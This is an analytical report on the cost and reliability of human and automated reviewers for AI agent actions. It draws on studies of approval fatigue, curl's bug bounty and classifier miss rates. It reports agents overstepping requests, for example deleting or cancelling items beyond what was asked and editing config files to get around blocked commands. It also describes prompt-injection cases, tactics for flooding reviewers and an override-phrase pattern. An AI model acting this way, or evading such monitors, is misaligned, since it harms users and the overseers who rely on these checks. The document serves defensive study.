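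A filter saves less money when many items are risky. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the cheaper models, would have flagged about 900 of the 1,500 videos, judging by its error rates. Having people review only those would have cost about $610 in total, a saving of only 37%, because more than half of the videos were risky. Attacks are far rarer in most inboxes, so a filter with few false alarms would leave people much less to read.

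### Why average capacity misleads

The staffing formula gives a minimum. Suppose three reviewers can handle 216 five-minute items a day and 200 normally arrive, but one day an extra 800 come in. Over the 60 working days that start with this burst, arrivals average about 213 a day, which is still below capacity. Yet the team can clear only 16 extra items a day, so the backlog lasts for 50 working days. An item that arrives at the end of the first day joins a queue of 784, which is more than three and a half days' work.

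Queues also form without a burst, because items arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. For a single reviewer, a standard result from queueing theory is

average time to a decision = average review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's available time spent on reviews. The formula assumes that items arrive at random and that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. With five-minute reviews, the average time to a decision is 10 minutes at 50% utilisation, 25 minutes at 80%, 50 minutes at 90% and 100 minutes at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. Several reviewers who share a queue can run at higher utilisation before waits become this long, but they also need some spare time.

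Waiting for a review can cost more than the review itself. If an employee sits idle for 50 minutes while an agent waits for approval, the company loses $50 of their time at $60 an hour, while a five-minute review costs $5. The loss is smaller if the employee has other work to do. If the review happens after the agent has acted, a delay instead gives the attacker more time to use whatever they obtained.

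### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker can create a burst on purpose. At the bug-report study's price for text, one dollar buys about 3,400 plausible reports. Reading each for five minutes would take 283 hours and cost about $17,600 at the median analyst's wage. Even if the attacker had to buy a $1 account for every report, sending them would cost about a fifth as much as reading them. The study's o4-mini filter could check all 3,400 for about $9, and people would then read only the reports it flagged.

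An attacker can flood reviewers with harmless reports that take time to dismiss, then slip a hostile one in among them or wait for the operator to shorten the reviews. If the volume doubles and the operator hires nobody, reviewers have half as much time for each item. A limit on submissions per account helps only if accounts are hard to get.

There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately done this to a language-model application. Open-source maintainers have experienced something similar, mostly from people who seemed to think they were helping.

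### Security reports to the curl project

curl is a free tool and software library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, and a security team of seven assesses the reports. From April 2019 the project paid rewards for confirmed ones, a scheme known as a bug bounty.

For years this worked well. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and an earlier post on the programme's statistics that the team received 477 reports in the first five and a half years and confirmed 15% of them as vulnerabilities. Another 65% described no bug, but the team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes. The team took a median of 36 hours to decide whether a report described a real security problem. Even then, Stenberg warned that long, convincing but wrong reports could act as a denial of service, because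 the team has to stop other work to assess them.

In 2025 language models made such reports easy to produce, and the share that the team could confirm fell below 5%. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), each report took three or four team members between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work, worth $93 to $745 at the median US analyst's wage. If one report in 20 was genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours, or about $1,900 to $14,900, on each vulnerability it found. The average bounty up to 2024 was $1,220, so the labour probably cost more than the bounty.

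Most of the curl team worked on it part time, and some members might have had only three hours a week, which a single difficult report could take up. Eight reports arrived in one week in July 2025. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 20 December, Stenberg (2025) counted twelve in a week, none of them confirmed, and felt he had done nothing but handle them.

The project tried several ways of discouraging bad reports. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Stenberg also considered an entry fee but decided that international payments would create more work and put off some genuine reporters. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

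curl was not typical at that point. HackerOne, the platform that ran the programme, compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found no meaningful increase in their reports. By April, however, maintainers of 27 other projects, Ruby among them, had told Stenberg that they were seeing more and better reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) lists them, though he calls his poll unscientific.

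The quality of the reports curl received recovered after the bounty ended, and from March 2026 the team again confirmed 15% to 16% of them. Better AI tools probably explain much of the change, so the effect of ending the bounty is hard to determine. The volume kept rising, and by May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). If reports still took as long to assess as they did in 2025, assessment alone would take 10 to 84 hours a week.

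Better reports increased the workload, because for each real vulnerability somebody has to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. A detector with few false alarms can also create a heavy workload if each correct alarm requires a long investigation.

Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier posts that the team then accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026 and used the month to rest and catch up on other work. When the pause ended, he knew of no harm from it but said it was too early to be sure. From 26 October, the project moved less serious reports to its public issue tracker, where outsiders can help assess them.

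In early November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined reported 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg passed them to his colleagues over several days to spread out the work. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong.

Proposed code changes have not caused the same trouble. About 200 automated jobs test each one, and nobody has to look at it until it passes. A vulnerability report has no equivalent test, because a person has to understand the claim before judging it.

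The operator of an email assistant can't put off incoming messages as easily as curl can put off vulnerability reports. Most of those reports can wait until August, but an assistant that stops reading email for a month is useless.

### Three meanings of "does not scale"

People who say that human review doesn't scale may mean that it costs too much, that it takes too long, or that there aren't enough qualified reviewers. Two invented cases show that these problems don't always occur together. One is an internal assistant for 50 employees that proposes 40 sensitive actions a day, and the other is a public service that handles 10 million items a day. In both, each review takes one minute and reviewers earn the median analyst's pay unless stated otherwise.

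Manually reviewing everything an assistant reads is too expensive. Reviewing only the internal assistant's 40 daily actions costs about $41 a day, or $10,400 over 250 working days. But if each employee asks for one summary of 200 emails a day, there are 10,000 emails to check. That takes 28 reviewers and costs $10,400 a day, as much as a year of checking actions. For the public service, reviewing every item costs about $3.8 billion a year, or $365 million at the $6 outsourced rate.

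During office hours, a colleague can approve the internal assistant's actions within a few minutes. Approving them at night as well would mean keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock, which takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness, and costs about $543,000 a year in pay. At 40 requests a day, that is $37 per request, so it is usually better to let actions requested at night wait until morning.

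The public service can staff the night shift more efficiently because it has enough work to keep a large team busy at any hour. It can also shorten its queues by hiring more reviewers. But hiring can't reduce the delay below the time a review takes, and a user who expects an answer in seconds won't wait a minute for each step.

**There are too few qualified reviewers for the public service.** The internal assistant needs one competent reviewer and a substitute for absences. The public service would need about 27,800 reviewers on duty each day, which means 38,900 on the payroll to cover a seven-day week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 192,900 security analyst jobs in the United States in 2025, so the service would need a fifth of them. If each review took five minutes, it would need about 194,000 reviewers, more than the national total. Outsourced reviewers may be easier to find, but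 the service would have to train them and test whether they can recognise an attack.

The shortage eases if people review only the items a detector flags. If each flagged item takes ten minutes to investigate, the public service needs about 3,900 reviewers when the detector flags 1% of items and about 390 when it flags 0.1%. Since nearly all items are harmless, the false-alarm rate largely determines how many reviewers the service has to hire.

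## Measuring how many attacks human reviewers catch

Reviewers may fail to recognise an attack even when there are enough of them to look at every item. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a single clearly dangerous command about one time in seven when it appeared among routine approval prompts.

### One dangerous command per session

Each tester saw the command once, partway through a coding session in a test environment, and a research vendor recorded whether they approved it. The test changed only the displayed text, not the agent's real request, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

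They refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, which is a miss rate of 86.4%. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
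| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 commands. If human and machine errors were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6, so those 116 commands were probably harder for people to catch too.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this fall, but so could differences between testers. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the command late may have included more who never read prompts. Anthropic doesn't say in its post how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the timing of the command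 was randomised.

### Weaknesses of the study

Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier and presumably chose the commands. Its post doesn't list them or give the number of different ones. If there were nine commands in equal numbers, a classifier that always missed one of them would also score 89%, and nobody could predict from that score how it would do on a tenth. The classifier has done much worse in other tests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which introduces a rival approver and so also involves a conflict of interest, reports that 62.7% of the dangerous tasks on one benchmark still ended in harm with Claude Code's classifier switched on.

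The human figure of 13.6% has a different problem from the classifier's 89%. The testers weren't working on their own machines or projects, so they had little to lose, and a person who assumes that a test environment is disposable has a fair reason to approve a destructive command in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 82.2% of the software practitioners surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful. Nobody has measured either effect, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for an engineer guarding a production database. Even if people protecting their own systems caught three times as many commands, they would still miss 59%.

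The post also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would catch about as many dangerous commands as they did. In real use, people refuse only about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their 17% catch rate early in a session shows that some of them were reading the prompts, but their 5% catch rate after 50 prompts is hardly better than random refusal.

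Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval around 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%.

A bigger limitation is that the planted commands were not prompt injections and had no connection with the agent's task. An injection can steer an agent through several steps so that the final request looks like part of the work, which should make it harder to spot than an unrelated command. On the other hand, many people would understand a request to email tax documents to a stranger better than they would understand a shell command.

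In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real injection. They had 303 participants complete tasks with help from an agent that the researchers had compromised. In five of the nine scenarios, the attack corrupted what the agent read. In one of these, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive risks from AI. Technical experts were more vulnerable in some scenarios, which Li and colleagues put down to experts trusting the agent's process and paying less attention to its content.

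These participants had a job to finish and were not told to look for attacks, so 8.6% is not the catch rate of a dedicated reviewer. It is better evidence about a common arrangement in which the person using the assistant is also expected to catch attacks.

### Approval rates in real use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's approval prompts. By August, they accepted 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

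A reviewer's approval rate alone can't show how many attacks they catch, because most requests are harmless and a good reviewer should approve them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Two reviewers can also have the same approval rate and very different miss rates. Suppose each sees 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous. One refuses both dangerous requests and 28 harmless ones, while the other refuses 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but the second reviewer misses both attacks.

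The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer things that users didn't want. Anthropic's posts don't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of request.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. A plan is written in ordinary language, it comes before the work starts, and the user probably has an opinion about it. But users often reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, so the 39% isn't a catch rate for dangerous plans.

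The clearest evidence that approval prompts tire users is how many users avoid them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Of all users, 62% had at some point skipped permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

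Sessions that skip approval prompts reduce the protection further. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when they see a prompt, and a quarter of dangerous commands occur in sessions without prompts, the overall catch rate is about 10%. Broad allow-rules would lower it further. An operator that counts manual approval as a safeguard therefore needs to check how many of its users have it switched on.

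Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and in 2.4% of those where the classifier decided.

This evidence comes from real work with real stakes, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The flagging could also distort the comparison. Anthropic doesn't describe what triggers a flag. If a blocked command does, for instance, the classifier group would include many sessions in which nothing bad happened, and its harm rate would look low.

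### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviews suggest why. One developer complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. Deadlines had a similar effect on several people. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and shouldn't be treated as a lasting preference. Otherwise, a system that learns from past clicks could learn to approve the kinds of requests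 its user was too tired to read.

Attention varies with the request, however. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. More than half said they would never grant an agent administrator access.

These answers are self-reported, and the participants were recruited through professional contacts and social media. People can also read a command carefully without recognising that it is dangerous, so the 47.7% and Anthropic's 13.6% could both be accurate.

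Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% for developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Employers therefore can't assume that developers who review code more carefully also check actions more carefully before approving them.

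Developers who knew of the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that general warnings are enough, though the survey can't establish causes and so doesn't show that warnings make people careless.

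Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve actions without careful review in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

### Damage to users' files

Surveys can't show whether inattention leads to harm. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access, mostly from GitHub issues and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, somebody had suffered confirmed harm; the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and then reviewed and refined its labels.

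Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Most often, in 80 reports, there was no review because the user had let the agent act without asking. Less often, in 31 reports, a person misjudged an approval prompt that didn't contain enough information for a sound decision. Some reports fall into both groups.

Even an attentive reviewer can miss an attack if the approval prompt doesn't show what a command will do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues give a similar example with a malicious dependency, a piece of outside code that a project relies on. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the build reads the user's private login key.

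Prompt injection contributed to 21 of the reports, compared with 130 in which the agent simply did the wrong thing. These counts may understate how common or harmful injection is, because a victim is less likely to notice a stolen password than an empty folder. The collection also can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because people seldom publicly report the dangerous commands they refused.

### Rules that users write in advance

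If repeated prompts tire people out, one alternative is to let them decide once and have the software apply the decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

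One group approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven overreach actions, and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action, and this difference was statistically reliable.

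The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most overreach therefore triggered a prompt, and participants approved two-thirds of those prompts. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreach action without blocking any necessary one, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

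Yan couldn't determine why people who had written rules approved more at the prompt. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already taken care of safety, but the experiment didn't test this. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time once the minutes spent writing them were counted. But the simulated day was short, and a rule that takes a minute to write could save far more time over a year.

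None of the overreach came from an attacker, and some of it was arguably welcome. In the group that decided every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of overreach.

That is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, and differences in design could explain the gap. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while Anthropic's study had one planted command in a long coding session. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of familiar acts and answered at most 18 prompts.

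### The case for human reviewers

People who stop to investigate can catch many more attacks than people clicking through prompts. The bug-report researchers judged that a careful reader could stop most of their hostile reports, but they did not measure how many busy maintainers would catch.

Anthropic also accepts that a careful person can do better than its classifier. In March it described switching to the classifier as "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, since the classifier had missed 17% of a small set of real cases of an agent overstepping. Some of those cases were in the set only because an employee had refused the action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

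A reviewer may also have information that the software lacks, such as whether a supplier really changed its bank account last week. To use it, the reviewer needs time and a prompt that makes clear what is about to happen. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. More detailed prompts usually accompany edits to files or whole plans.

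### Prompts that show consequences

Reviewers cannot detect some attacks from the requested action alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a careful reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

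The redesigned prompt starts with the user's original restriction, word for word. Below it are the file's history and the exact action the agent proposes. A single sentence above the buttons connects them by stating that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind that sentence. The prompt doesn't include a judgement on whether the action breaks the rule, so the reviewer decides.

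Hossain and colleagues compared this design with three others. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design, made 12 decisions apiece, and half of the requests were unsafe. The last column gives the cost of the median decision at the median US security analyst's wage:

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
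| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | $0.28 |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | $0.40 |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | $0.67 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | $0.57 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Replacing a short description with the full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. A redesigned prompt that organised the same facts around the consequence cut them by another 8.3 points, but this further reduction is uncertain, since the estimate after statistical adjustment ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewers were about five seconds faster with the redesigned prompt than with the log, though both took at least twice as long as the short description.

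The redesign didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the new prompt. They were also given accurate summaries. In practice, software has to work out the consequence first, and it detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A confident summary that left out the raw invoice rows could make a reviewer more likely to approve the file.

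Half the requests were unsafe, which probably makes all four designs look better than they would in practice, because volunteers who keep seeing bad requests have a reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend testing this directly.

The cost of preventing an unsafe approval also depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and reviewers perform as well as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the redesigned prompt would add 4.7 hours of work per 1,000 requests, worth about $290, and prevent 0.31 unsafe approvals, at a cost of roughly $950 each. Reviewers would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests. If only one request in 10,000 were unsafe, preventing each unsafe approval would cost about $9,500. The redesign could easily be worth that for bank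 transfers, but hardly for every command a coding agent runs.

An operator can measure its own reviewers much as Anthropic measured the testers, by showing them fake dangerous requests that do nothing when approved. If the reviewers refused 14 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between about 8% and 22%. The operator should also count how many ordinary requests the reviewers refuse, and should include some attacks like the invoice file, where the final action looks harmless.

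## Choosing an automated detector and measuring its price and errors

Automated detectors range from a list of forbidden phrases to a second agent that investigates each action. The four common kinds check different data, which largely determines which attacks they miss.

| Detector | What it reads | Added delay | Price | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The characters of a text or command | Too short to notice | Close to zero | Rewording, or an ordinary command that runs harmful code |
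| Small trained classifier | A passage of text | Usually under a tenth of a second | About $0.03 per 1,000 passages | Attacks unlike its training examples |
| General language model as judge | A whole document, plus written instructions | Usually one to several seconds | $1.00 to $2.70 per 1,000 bug reports | Plausible text with nothing visibly suspicious in it |
| Action reviewer | The proposed action, the user's request and often the session so far | About 3 seconds | $17 per 1,000 coding tasks | Harm that the command's text doesn't reveal, or unclear consent |

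The classifier's price is based on the assumption that a machine costs $1 an hour and checks ten passages a second. The judge's prices come from the bug-report study. The action reviewer's price and delay come from *Shall We Approve?*, which tested approvers for coding agents.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule compares a string of characters with a list. For incoming text, the list might contain phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". For actions, it is usually an allowlist. Commands on the list, such as `git status`, run without asking for approval, and all others go to a person. The same input always gets the same result, and anyone can read the list to find out why.

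Allowlists still leave people with a lot to approve. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports that a standard allowlist interrupted the user on 28.5% of tool calls, or 8,016 approval prompts. It allowed file edits inside the project and common development commands, but required approval for deletions, chained commands and inline Python. At the paper's assumed five seconds per prompt, responding to them all would take about 11 hours.

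Users can avoid the prompts by writing broader rules, but these remove much of the protection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run any program it has written. One user had allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which only runs a project's tests.

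Many security policies can't be written as permission patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain English, in a file called CLAUDE.md. An automated estimate found that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and a sample labelled by people suggested that the true share was much lower. Permission patterns can't enforce a rule like "never commit secrets", for example, because they don't inspect what a file contains.

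### Trained classifiers and language models as judges

A small classifier turns a passage into tokens, passes them through a neural network and produces a score between 0 and 1. To train it, developers give it examples labelled as attacks or harmless text and adjust the network until its scores match the labels. The operator then chooses a threshold and flags any passage that scores above it.

Many classifiers accept only a few hundred tokens at a time, so software splits a long document into passages and flags the document if any passage scores too high. Checking more passages raises the document's chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, it could flag 18% of harmless 20-passage documents.

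A classifier can also fail on attacks that don't resemble its training data. Meta's PromptGuard classifiers, for instance, did much worse than a general model on the hostile bug reports.

A general model needs no special training to check for prompt injection. The operator writes a policy, adds the item to check and asks the model for a verdict. The policy can cover matters specific to one company, such as which suppliers may request a payment. However, the model has to read the hostile text, so the text can influence its verdict too.

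For detectors that charge by the token,

price per 1,000 checks = tokens per check × price per million tokens ÷ 1,000

At an example price of $1 per million tokens, checking 1,000 emails of 500 tokens each costs $0.50, and checking 1,000 web pages of 5,000 tokens each costs $5. The policy counts towards the length of each check, so a 1,000-token policy triples the price of checking those emails. Reasoning adds tokens too, which providers usually charge at a higher rate. Operators can substitute their provider's current price.

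Action reviewers tend to cost more because they reread the session. Suppose each action adds 500 tokens to the session and the reviewer reads all of it every time. At the same example price, reviewing 50 actions costs about $0.64 and reviewing 100 costs about $2.53, so doubling the actions roughly quadruples the cost. Providers reduce this cost by charging less for text they have recently processed and cached.

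### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the approval system that Anthropic made the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Actions that only read, such as searching files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. Users can exempt particular commands from this check, but auto mode drops the broadest of these exemptions, such as one for all Python commands.

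The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an injection would normally appear. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't see the file, but the agent's attempt to send the passwords is reason enough to block the action.

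This design leaves out useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. When Anthropic included the missing text, the classifier did worse on a test of agents overstepping their instructions.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a language model instructed to block if in doubt answers yes or no in a single token. If this stage flags the action, the model receives the same input again and reasons before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse almost all of the processing from the first stage.

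The first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, so the slower, reasoned check is seldom needed. If a reasoned check costs ten times as much as a quick one, the two stages together cost as much as 1.85 quick checks per action on average, compared with ten if every action gets a reasoned check.

The standard policy has more than 20 blocking rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, sending it to outside destinations, disabling logs and skipping code review. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted. A company can add its own domains and storage to the trusted list.

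When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the process if nobody is there. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the checks may slightly increase cost and delay, but gives no figures. It still recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment.

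### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies first on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and blocks network access. Actions within those limits need no approval. For anything else, such as downloading a package, the agent has to request approval. The request goes to the user in manual mode and to a second Codex agent with Auto-review.

According to OpenAI, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It can also inspect files to fill gaps, though it rarely does. It therefore has more context than auto mode's classifier, but an injection in a tool result can reach it.

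When the reviewer denies an action, the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews of that turn. The user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the other 720 needed approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

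People therefore handled three interruptions instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction in this example and roughly 200-fold overall. If each interruption takes ten seconds and reviewers earn the median US security analyst's wage, the cost of handling them falls from about $124 to $0.52.

Neither this reduction nor the approval rate of about 99% is evidence of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would interrupt nobody.

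### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have tested their reviewers on several sets of actions. An independent test of auto mode by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, produced much higher error rates:

| Reviewer | Test set | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | 17% | |
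| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode, independent test | 253 actions from 128 ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review | Internal requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% | |
| Auto-review | Synthetic injections that try to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% | |
| Auto-review | MonitoringBench (hard), counting a run as caught if any action was refused | 3.9% | |

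None of the auto mode results measures prompt injection. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for agents that overstep or make honest mistakes, and argues that blocking a dangerous action helps regardless of the cause.

OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate does cover prompt injection, but it excludes some types of attack. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of these extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They don't give the number of cases, so the uncertainty in the result is unknown. They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

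The test of Auto-review's false-alarm rate treats users' decisions as correct. If a tired user approved something dangerous and Auto-review refused it, the test counts that correct refusal as a false alarm. The true rate on harmless requests could therefore be lower than 0.9%.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, nine of which the classifier allowed. The true rate for similar actions could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't authorised overwriting the project's shared history.

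A low false-alarm rate can still affect many sessions. At a rate of 0.4% per action, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless actions would have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. This is tolerable because a false alarm usually makes the agent retry and doesn't require human review.

### Why the miss rates of 17% and 81% differ

Ji and colleagues asked Claude Code to perform four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with several similar jobs, some belonging to other people. The 128 requests varied in how precise they were, how many items they could affect and whether those items were in live use. A fixed rule determined which items the agent could touch in each case.

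The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the request. Auto mode blocked 27 of those and allowed 115, which gives the 81% miss rate. It also blocked 22 of the 111 actions that stayed within the request. A language model classified each action using the fixed rule, and a person who checked 50 of the classifications agreed with 44.

The miss rate was higher partly because this test included actions the classifier never checked. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows automatically. If the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting an object, it sometimes edited the file that listed them instead. On the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%.

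Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the requests. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items next to each other, whereas Anthropic collected cases from its employees' sessions. Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it often can't determine who owns a job. Ji and colleagues treat their result as a stress test and don't claim that it contradicts Anthropic's figure.

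The miss rate also depended heavily on the kind of task. Removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the rate would have been 64%. The test environment contributed to the misses, because the normal commands were sometimes unavailable and project files controlled the simulated systems. The 81% miss rate is therefore more relevant to projects whose files configure live servers than to ordinary software projects, where editing a file usually changes only the code.

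Auto mode's benefit on whole tasks was small in this test. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with it and 29.7% with all permission checks off. The classifier blocked more dangerous actions on live systems, but its false-alarm rate there was 34.8%, compared with 9.2% on less important systems.

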